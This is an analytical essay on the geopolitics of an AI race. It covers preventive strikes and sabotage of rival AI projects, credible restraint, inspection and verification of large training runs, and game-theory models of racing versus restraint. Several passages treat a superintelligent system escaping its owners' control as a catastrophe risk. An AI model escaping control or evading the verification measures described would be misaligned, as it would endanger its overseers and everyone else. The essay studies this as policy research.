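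Fearon grants that an AI system able to control the minds of generals or leaders would defeat all these measures. He finds this fanciful, and complains that people can't usefully discuss policy if they may imagine any power at all for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is fair, and superintelligence might find methods that no human planner has considered, but a government can't work out from this which of its defences would fail, or how likely that is. The specific obstacles Fearon identifies still make a reliable disarming strike look very difficult.

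His argument is less reassuring about the adjustment period. Most of his countermeasures take time, and AI could weaken a state's existing forces before their replacements were ready. He accepts that rebuilding a secure deterrent could itself be dangerous, and that in a severe crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike. He also thinks an early lead in AI could help a state seize territory in some places, for instance by disabling American forces at the start of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. That would be a serious military advantage, but far from a decisive one.

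### Attacking a rival's AI projects

Leaders act on what they believe, and they might fear a decisive advantage that Fearon rightly considers unattainable. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller therefore treats beliefs about AI as more important for stability than the actual rate of progress. He is concerned with preventive attack, in which a state strikes now because it expects to be worse off if it waits. Possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and the people who build them. The methods range from missile strikes to cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination.

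A state that fell behind would still attack only if it thought that was better than its other options. China's leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI system developed by a private company. They might also let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to use faster. Bombing American laboratories would then destroy something China hoped to exploit.

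Nuclear deterrence gives both countries another reason for caution. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Mueller cites the same paper in raising the opposite case, where the state that gets AGI first attacks to keep others from catching up. That state would have less to fear than one that had fallen behind, but it might also have better weapons and more confidence in them.

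Rendall and colleagues do not rule out preventive war. They point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop a change it considered dangerous. They think an attack would be most likely if a government had clear evidence of an intelligence explosion in its rival's laboratories, meaning a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. The shift in power would also be largest and fastest in that case. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so the AI race could push the existing dispute over the island towards war.

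### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent. Under what the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction, each state would warn its rivals that it would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one country dominance over the rest, so no state would attempt one. If the arrangement worked, it would deal with the commitment problem directly, because no state would become strong enough to break its promises safely.

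Critics doubt that sabotage can deter as nuclear weapons do. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their response *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sought to identify what would have to change for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence. A cyberattack may only delay a project whose owners have copies elsewhere, whereas a few nuclear warheads can destroy a city for good. Mueller adds that the American AI industry is large, has many redundant parts, and is mostly privately owned. Keeping it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be physically difficult and politically unattractive.

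A threat also deters only if the other side expects to be left alone when it complies. Mueller, drawing on a commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, observes that a state losing the race might gain by attacking the leader's best project, even if it suffered an equal attack in return, because its own projects are less valuable. This makes the laggard's threat believable, but it also means the leader could suffer sabotage whether or not it was seeking dominance. The leader would then have little reason to hold back, and good reason to hide and protect its work.

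Above all, the proposal requires each state to see how far its rivals have got. A government that notices a breakthrough too late can no longer stop it, and one that acts on a false alarm has needlessly attacked a nuclear power. Mueller expects that outsiders will struggle to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that analysts can count planes and missiles but have only rough and often mistaken measures of what AI systems can do.

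Even fairly good intelligence may produce mostly false alarms when dangerous projects are rare. If 50 out of 1,000 projects are close to giving their owner a decisive advantage, and an intelligence service raises the alarm for 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, it will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. About two-thirds of its alarms will be wrong. Disclosing capabilities could reduce such errors, but the leader would also show its rivals when and where to strike.

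### How a leading state could show restraint

The leader could try to make its promises believable instead of relying on threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. The paper presents this as being in America's own interest, since a preventive war would do great harm even to the winner. Promises of restraint would also have to cover private laboratories, because rivals may not distinguish them from the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American national power.

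Any such promise faces two problems, which Patell and Guest call power shift and type shift. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial after AI had multiplied its wealth and power. Its intentions could also change, either because new leaders took office or because the old ones came to want dominance once it was within reach.

They use a simple game to show that a penalty for attacking could help where a gesture of goodwill would not. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 50 from overpowering its rival. If it first spends an unrecoverable 10 on a gesture of goodwill, attacking later still leaves it with 40, while restraint leaves it with −10. An aggressive government would therefore make the same gesture as a peaceful one, and the rival would learn nothing from it. If the government instead faces a penalty of 60 for attacking, then attacking yields −10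 and restraint yields 0, so even an aggressive government holds back. The rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces, but it does need to be sure that the penalty is larger than the gain and will be imposed.

Most of the measures the United States could begin soon fall short of this standard:

| Commitment | What would make it credible | Where Patell and Guest think it fails |
|---|---|---|
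| Public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | Voters and foreign governments would punish a broken promise | Voters may not mind a betrayal that benefits them, and a dominant state can ignore foreigners |
| Appointing officials known for restraint | Their past statements and decisions | They may leave office, or behave differently with far more power |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave | The systems would refuse to help overpower another state | Developers cannot guarantee refusal, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it |
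| Chips that block certain capabilities | The limit would be physical | The technology may take several years, and permitted research could still produce new weapons |
| Stronger congressional control over first strikes | A president who acted alone would pay a political price | A law could miss a short attack without soldiers, and covert action has its own exemptions |

Patell and Guest think several of these measures together may reassure a rival even if no single one would. Regular diplomacy would help a little by showing whether American aims were changing, though private assurances are easy to give. Some measures could also backfire. Tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes might reassure Beijing about how Washington would use new AI weapons, but it might instead convince Beijing that they were coming.

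Three more speculative mechanisms would impose heavier penalties or remove the option of attacking. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. AI chips might suit this purpose, because American companies could use them remotely while another country kept the power to destroy them. But a loss that seems enormous today may look small to a state with superintelligence, and that state might take the chips back by force. Destroying them at the first sign of an attack would help, since an aggressor would then have to hit its victim and the escrow site at once.

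Active shields are weapons designed to fire only in response to aggression. They would have to make up enough of the American arsenal that the remainder could not carry out a first strike, and their method of detecting who attacked first would have to be impossible to fool. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. The Iran nuclear agreement is a loose precedent, because it restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an enemy who could fake the signs of an American first strike could cripple the United States without firing a shot. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely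 to accept any of these mechanisms today, and they are not sure it should.

Every commitment that depends on how AI systems are built faces two problems. First, the United States would have to prove that its known systems had the promised limits and that it had no secret systems without them. Second, it would have to ensure that a restricted system could not help build an unrestricted successor. Locking the restriction into every later generation might solve the second problem, but it would make mistakes in the original design hard to correct.

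Patell and Guest therefore think credible restraint would be very difficult if a rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They are more hopeful if the rival has doubts, as it probably would, about whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it, or whether it would last. Restraint then only has to make waiting look better than war, which is easier than making waiting look safe.

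The worked example can show how D's decision to attack depends on how certain it is that R will subjugate it. Suppose D values its independence at 100. It would lose that independence if it lost a war now, and might also lose it when R gains a decisive advantage next period. Conventional fighting still costs 2 and nuclear retaliation another 100. If D is certain that R will subjugate it, attacking makes sense even at a 40 per cent risk of retaliation. If it puts the chance of subjugation at 60 per cent, it should attack only when the risk of retaliation is below 8 per cent. At 50 per cent it should not attack at all, because it would also lose its independence if it lost the war.

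The figures depend on the assumptions, and a limited strike on a data centre would put D's independence at less risk than a full war. But the figures suggest that even imperfect reassurance can prevent a war that complete distrust would cause. They give less reason to expect large-scale cooperation, since a state that decides not to attack may still race as fast as it can. The two countries would not need promises about how a decisive advantage would be used if they accepted limits that kept either from gaining one, or if they agreed not to build superintelligence at all, as Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman favour. Each would instead need to know that the other was complying now, which would probably require inspection.

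## Why states resist inspection even when both want limits

Two rivals that could inspect each other thoroughly enough would not have to trust each other's intentions, because each would find out at once if the other cheated and could respond. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, therefore find it puzzling that states so seldom limit their weapons. The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and rivals could in principle keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons on both sides.

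The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a government can prove it is complying by giving the other side enough access. But inspectors also learn other things. A visit to a military base may confirm that it holds no banned missiles but also show the visitors how to attack the base. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may expose secrets that a rival can exploit.

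### When both sides can accept the same inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could build weapons in secret and state A wants to be sure that it doesn't. For a deal to hold, A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B would not risk it, but A must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If spying alone can't detect enough, a deal is possible only if B can safely allow the inspection needed to deter cheating. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

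A simplified example shows how the range of inspection that suits both sides can disappear. Suppose A's spies have a 40 per cent chance of catching B without any inspection, and B would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught. If p is the chance of detection, cheating stops being worthwhile once 10p is at least 30(1 − p), so A needs p to be at least 75 per cent. Suppose the deal is worth 20 to A, and every extra 10 percentage points of detection exposes secrets of B's that would be worth 4 to A in a conflict. A will keep the deal until p reaches 90 per cent, so inspections that bring p to between 75 and 90 per cent suit both sides. If every 10 points exposed secrets worth 6 instead, A would keep the deal only until p reached about 73 per cent, which is too low to deter B from cheating.

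| Situation | B's gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed | Value to A of secrets exposed per extra 10 points | Most detection B can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating brings little | 5 | 33% | 10 | 60% | Deal without inspectors |
| Inspections expose little | 30 | 75% | 4 | 90% | Deal with inspectors |
| Inspections expose a lot | 30 | 75% | 10 | 60% | No deal |
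| Cheating brings a decisive advantage | 190 | 95% | 4 | 90% | No deal |

The last row is the worrying one for AI. If a secret project could give its owner a decisive advantage, A would need to be almost certain of detecting it, and even fairly discreet inspections might expose too much.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections exposed nothing useful, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. B could open up until A was nearly certain to detect cheating. If B then cheated, A would be no worse off than without a deal, because B would have armed anyway. High stakes therefore don't rule out an agreement on AI if states can check compliance while exposing very little. But the result assumes that keeping the deal does not weaken A's ability to respond. A country that had closed its most advanced AI projects might need months to restart them, and by then a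 cheating rival could be well ahead.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself rather than hidden weapons. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how to attack him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like these. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request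 would endanger the regime.

American leaders mostly took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspections as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Many people later supposed he wanted Iran to believe he still had them, but Koblentz found no evidence for this.

Some scholars think that no inspection could have proved Iraq's innocence. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, did so at modest cost. This shows that a thorough search was technically possible, but the group could search so freely only because the regime had already fallen, which was what Saddam had feared. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is harder to establish, since Washington may have had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. Still, the case suggests that a government that bars inspectors from a data centre may be hiding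 how its intelligence services use the building, rather than the training of a forbidden model.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Factories that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of those factories. Britain opposed inspections because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard." France relied on a British promise of help against Germany, and might have stopped believing that promise if it had seen how low the stocks were. A country whose AI programme was weaker than its allies supposed could have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

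The Cold War cases show that new ways of monitoring weapons can change the outcome. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in the 1970s, after satellites had made missiles easier to count. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers were harder to see. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for them, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty that banned these missiles allowed more limited visits, along with a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

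Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the trade-off important but doesn't show how often it, rather than hostility or domestic politics, prevented an agreement. Their best evidence is that officials in several countries discussed this trade-off in private and gave it as a reason for refusing.

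### Distinguishability and integration

Battleships and bombers posed different problems because of the technologies themselves. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain such differences by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to see more to rule out cheating when military and civilian uses look alike, and they learn more about things the agreement doesn't cover when the technology is widely used.

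| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets after 1970: best prospects for limits | Warships and aircraft: limits possible with spying or restricted visits |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits possible with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons and recent drones: a "dead zone" for arms control |

Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone, and states reached no agreement in four of them. The exception was biological weapons, which the 1972 convention bans without any procedure for checking compliance. They judged that 23 cases strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it, and five were neutral. That is a good record, though they graded the cases themselves. Some of the failures to agree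 may also have simpler causes. States have never agreed to limit motor vehicles, for example, perhaps because few governments wanted to.

A technology can move from one category to another. American intelligence could identify the purpose of early Soviet satellites fairly easily. From the 1970s, spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and both armed forces and companies came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, while the United States insisted the Shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it.

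Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, well away from the civilian launch centres, and the United States stopped demanding inspections to tell the two apart. How states choose to build and deploy a technology can therefore make it easier to limit.

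### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of its purpose would probably be buried in its source code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States would refuse, for fear of exposing other weapons or commercial products that rely on similar methods. The attributes that Vaynman and Volpe use to rate technologies mostly support this verdict for AI in general:

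| Attribute | AI in general | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | The same chips and buildings serve civilian and military users | Harder to detect cheating |
| Development | Developers use much the same training methods for both | Harder to detect cheating |
| Deployment | A company and an army can run the same model in similar data centres | Harder to detect cheating |
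| Speed of conversion | New instructions or some retraining may be enough | Harder to detect cheating |
| Range of uses | From medicine and translation to choosing military targets | Exposes more secrets |
| Cost of further use | Copying a model costs little once someone has trained it | Exposes more secrets |

However, AI was not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out those that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. Their verdict on AI is therefore a forecast from other technologies, and it covers a very wide field. A ban on military software would require inspectors to judge the purpose of a great many programs, while a limit on the largest training runs would involve far fewer sites.

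Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but make an exception for superintelligence. Building it would require the largest data centres, full of identifiable AI chips. Rivals could see these data centres by satellite without learning anything they couldn't already find out. No economy would yet depend on superintelligence, because nobody would have built it. States could also keep the chips used for training away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors checking the training chips would not see the military ones.

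This argument is persuasive that the project could be found, but less so that it could be identified. A satellite photo can show a huge data centre but not what its chips are doing. Companies also build huge data centres to train and run commercial models, and a forbidden system might look much like the next commercial one until someone tested it. The building inspectors need to check may also hold customers' data or a company's most valuable models, so it helps little that superintelligence itself would have no users yet.

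States would therefore have to create the separation that Katzke and Futerman describe. They could agree to do all training above a certain size at declared sites used only for that purpose, much as the Soviet Union put its missiles in silos. Inspectors could then examine those sites closely without seeing much else. But companies would lose some freedom in how they use their chips, and each country's most valuable projects would sit in a few known places, where a rival could more easily sabotage them.

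Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a trust dilemma, add that racing would be so dangerous for everyone that states could accept imperfect checks and some exposure of secrets. The worked example supports this reasoning, since a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter B if cheating would gain it 190 but being caught would restart a race that cost it 190. But B's leaders have to believe in that cost, and a government confident that it could control a superintelligence would mainly see the gain.

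Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour where states can't limit capabilities. States could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, for instance, and watch for attacks rather than inspect laboratories. But a state would discover a violation only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be too late if a rival had already gained a decisive advantage.

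### What inspectors could observe

A limit on training would require checks on chips, buildings, records and people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI, some inside the chips, some in separate equipment and some involving staff. Katzke and Futerman also favour combining methods, so that a state that evades one must still evade the others. Three independent methods that each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation would together catch it about 94 per cent of the time. Several discreet checks might therefore replace one intrusive inspection, provided that no single trick defeats them all.

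| Method | What it could reveal | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and estimates of power use | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | Little that a rival cannot already see | Available now, without the other side's consent |
| Tracking chip sales | How many AI chips a country has bought | Suppliers and customers | Possible now for new chips, harder for those already sold |
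| Security features inside chips | What kind of work a chip has done | Details of that work, and perhaps a way to disable the chip | Needs chips that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Whether many chips are working together on one training run | Traffic between chips, which may include parts of a model | Needs equipment inside the rival's data centres |
| Power and other physical sensors | How hard the chips are working | When and how heavily the owner uses them | Needs equipment at the site |
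| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether the owner's records are true | Code, data and the model itself | Needs complete records and a secure place to check them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects that nobody declared | Anything the staff know | Could start now, but sources may be in danger |

No international limit on AI training exists yet, so nobody knows how well these methods would work against a government determined to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* has a chapter on open problems. The chip-based methods probably need the most time, perhaps several years, which is what Patell and Guest allowed for chips that block certain capabilities.

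Inspection methods inside a data centre depend on one another. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so a device on the network could recognise a training run from the volume of traffic without reading the contents. Sensors could then help inspectors account for the site's total computing. If the chips worked for 10 million hours in a month and the declared projects cover only 8 million, the owner has to explain the rest. The owner might say that the chips were running weather simulations, so inspectors would also need a way to check non-AI work.

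Inspectors could check the declared projects by repeating parts of them. The developer would keep the training data and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors would choose some stages at random, start from the snapshot before each one, and see whether the same data and code produced the next snapshot. Checking 50 stages would reveal at least one false stage about 92 per cent of the time if 5 per cent of the stages were false, but only about 39 per cent of the time if 1 per cent were. Honest repetitions may also differ slightly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so inspectors would need to distinguish these differences from signs of a forged record.

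Repeating the work is probably the most revealing of these checks and also the most dangerous for the owner, because it requires the code, the data and the snapshots, which a thief would most want. One solution is a sealed computer in the owner's building that repeats the work and reports only whether the results match. The sensor at the missile factory worked on the same principle. But the owner would have to be sure that the computer didn't leak anything else, and the inspectors would have to be sure that the owner hadn't tampered with it.

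A neutral organisation could operate the equipment, but Coe and Vaynman note that a state may doubt the organisation's impartiality or suspect that the rival's spies have infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly did with the inspectors in Iraq. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. That might reduce the number of people who see a rival's secrets, but both governments would have to trust the AI system.

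People can reveal projects that no sensor would find. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. A treaty can't depend on such luck, but protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would make disclosures more likely. Whistleblowers would probably reveal more about American laboratories than Chinese ones, since speaking out is riskier in China. Coe and Vaynman found a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections, which the more closed Soviet Union resisted.

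### If AI needs less hardware

Most of these methods depend on advanced AI needing many chips in places that outsiders can find. Katzke and Futerman concede that a superintelligence project could become harder to control if developers learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduce the computing that training requires.

Spreading the work across more sites would make satellites less useful, but the project would still need about as many chips. Governments could count chips as they leave the factory, which is practical because few factories can make the most advanced ones.

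Better algorithms are a harder problem. Suppose a treaty caps any training run at 100 units of computing when a forbidden system would need 1,000. If the amount needed halves every year, it will fall to 62.5 after four years, and a developer could build the system without exceeding the cap. To keep the original margin, governments would have to lower the cap to 6.25 units by then. Inspections would then cover many more companies and universities, most of them doing ordinary civilian work, and inspectors would see more secrets unrelated to the treaty, which would move the agreement towards the dead zone.

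New algorithms are ideas that a few researchers can develop and test on a modest number of chips. To find them, inspectors would have to monitor what researchers read, discuss and try out. That would expose far more than counting chips would, and a small team could still hide its best idea.

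## Whether a realist should expect racing or restraint

The more a state would gain by cheating, the more reliable inspections have to be. Many realists assume the gain is so large that no practical inspection could stop states from racing to build superintelligence. Other realists think that a state concerned only with its own security will sometimes find restraint safer than racing. Several recent papers use game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, to work out when it would be.

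### Cooperation as self-help

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when outsiders cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. When both are true, even peaceful states have reason to arm and to suspect each other. A state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours if defence is easier and the difference between the weapons is visible.

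Jervis compared states to hunters in a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Together the hunters can catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. They would all prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will leave first. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Jervis thought cooperation more likely when joint restraint brings larger gains, when a state loses less by being the only one to hold back, and when each side is more confident that the other will cooperate.

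Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart, but it is less clear whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. Rendall and colleagues cite warnings that it will help attackers, for instance by letting them invent new biological weapons. They also cite proposals to develop AI in forms that favour defenders, which they think need more research. If attackers do benefit more, AI will combine the two conditions that Jervis considered most dangerous.

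Charles Glaser drew a more hopeful conclusion from realist premises in *Realists as Optimists* (1994). He complained that realists dwell on the risks of cooperating and neglect the risks of competing. A rival may cheat on an arms agreement, but a state that refuses to sign one may lose the arms race, or may win it and frighten its rival into doing something dangerous. A state that has to look after itself should compare these risks, and when competition is riskier, cooperation is a form of self-help, though Glaser did not claim that competition is always riskier.

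The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), thinks competition over AI is "much more accurately described as a security dilemma" than as an arms race. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), his reasons are that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, and that military spending on it is far below the abnormal growth that marks a real arms race. However, a test based on military budgets could miss a race between private companies, which build the most advanced systems.

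### One game in two versions

Suppose states A and B face a prisoner's dilemma in which each must choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had held back.

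Now suppose that any race, even by one state, has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −10 to both states, such as losing control of the system. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10, or 3.5.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff without the risk | A's payoff with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Race | Hold back | 5 | 3.5 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 0.8 |
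| Hold back | Race | 0 | −1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, since 4 is more than 3.5, but still prefers to race if B races, since 0.8 is more than −1. The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma. If q is A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back, restraint is worth 4q − (1 − q) to A, and racing is worth 3.5q + 0.8(1 − q). Restraint is worth more when q is above about 78 per cent.

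Neither state has become less selfish or more trusting in the second version, and still no authority stands above them. But the result is sensitive to the figures:

| Change to the second version | How sure A must be that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| The risk of catastrophe is 20% | 44% |
| The risk of catastrophe is 5% | A races however sure it is |
| Winning alone is worth 6 instead of 5 | A races however sure it is |
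| A rival's victory is worth −10 to A instead of 0 | 96% |
| The risk is 20% if both race and 10% if one does | 55% |

The most important assumption is that racing alone is dangerous. If a lone racer could cut the risk below about 6.7 per cent by taking its time, it would do better by racing, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. The catastrophe also has to be bad enough compared with the prize. At a 5 per cent risk, its payoff would have to be below −15, which is plausible if it means human extinction.

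A decisive advantage makes restraint harder because it makes winning more attractive and a rival's victory more frightening. If winning alone were worth 10, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would deter A only if the catastrophe were worse than −50. If defeat were as bad as catastrophe, A would need to be 96 per cent sure of B's restraint, which would require very good inspections.

Restraint also requires both governments to take the danger seriously. If B's leaders put the risk at 2 per cent, racing alone is worth 4.7 to them and they will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, even if its own leaders think the risk is 10 per cent.

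Adding states makes trust harder. If one state has to rely on three others, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all three hold back is only 73 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Few of them could afford the computing power that the most advanced systems need today, but cheaper methods would increase the number of possible racers.

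### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing make racing extremely dangerous. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. But a system able to defeat the world's armed forces would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. It could outpace every rival only if its abilities grew very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, it would give a few people enormous power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman add that a frightened rival might attack, and conclude that both states would prefer joint restraint.

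Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing. If the figures are arranged to match their description, a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But a payoff of 2 for racing alone seems low for a technology that is supposed to confer a decisive advantage, and they do not derive it from anything.

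Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that a threat to humanity is a threat to every state's survival, so states' failure to remove such threats is a problem for realism. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may face a likelier threat from its rival. They imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, they will build it. They would hold back only if they were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

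Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states could build trust by showing that they are rational. This is not enough in a trust dilemma, because a rational state races if it expects its rival to. Verification can help by changing what each state expects. How good it must be depends on whether the true threshold is closer to 11 per cent or 90 per cent.

Their weakest premise is that leaders are well informed about superintelligence. They can assume this for the sake of argument, since a government that had never thought about it would have no reason to race for it. But a government could easily believe that superintelligence would be powerful without believing that it would be dangerous. The argument about concentrated power has a similar gap. Citizens might dread concentrated power, but the leaders who decide whether to race might expect to hold that power themselves.

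### What states earn along the way

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, deals with AGI rather than superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that it combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model. The model compares states' strategies, taking into account what they earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI and what they believe about AGI's costs and arrival date. Roussel and colleagues cite it for both the temptation to race when rivals are close and the role of trust when both would prefer restraint.

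Economic gains made during the race could easily change the outcome of the two-version game. Suppose the growth from better AI adds 1 to a racing state's payoff, however the race ends. Racing alone is then worth 4.5 instead of 3.5, which is more than the 4 from joint restraint, and the trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Any added benefit above 0.5 has the same effect. This is a good reason to confine a treaty to superintelligence, so that states can keep most of the economic gains from ordinary AI.

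The weak point of such a model is that it relies on beliefs nobody can measure well. A government that expects AGI in three years may behave very differently from one that expects it in thirty, and its rival may not know which timeline it expects.

### A moratorium in each state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues built a model to test the claim that a moratorium on superintelligence goes against a state's interests. Two states each choose either to race or to pause and make their work completely safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. The other variables are the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage (W, from 0 to 1) and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence (σ).

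If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

where P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Suppose the two states are equal, so P is 0.5, the winner takes everything, so W is 1, and σ is 0.1. A state that races while the other pauses then raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. It should still pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

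An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing only its own choice. The formulas in the paper give these results for four cases:

| Case | C at which joint pausing becomes stable | C at which it becomes the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first case, with W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
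| The same as the first case, but one state has an 88% chance of winning if both choose alike | 3.6 | 3.6 |

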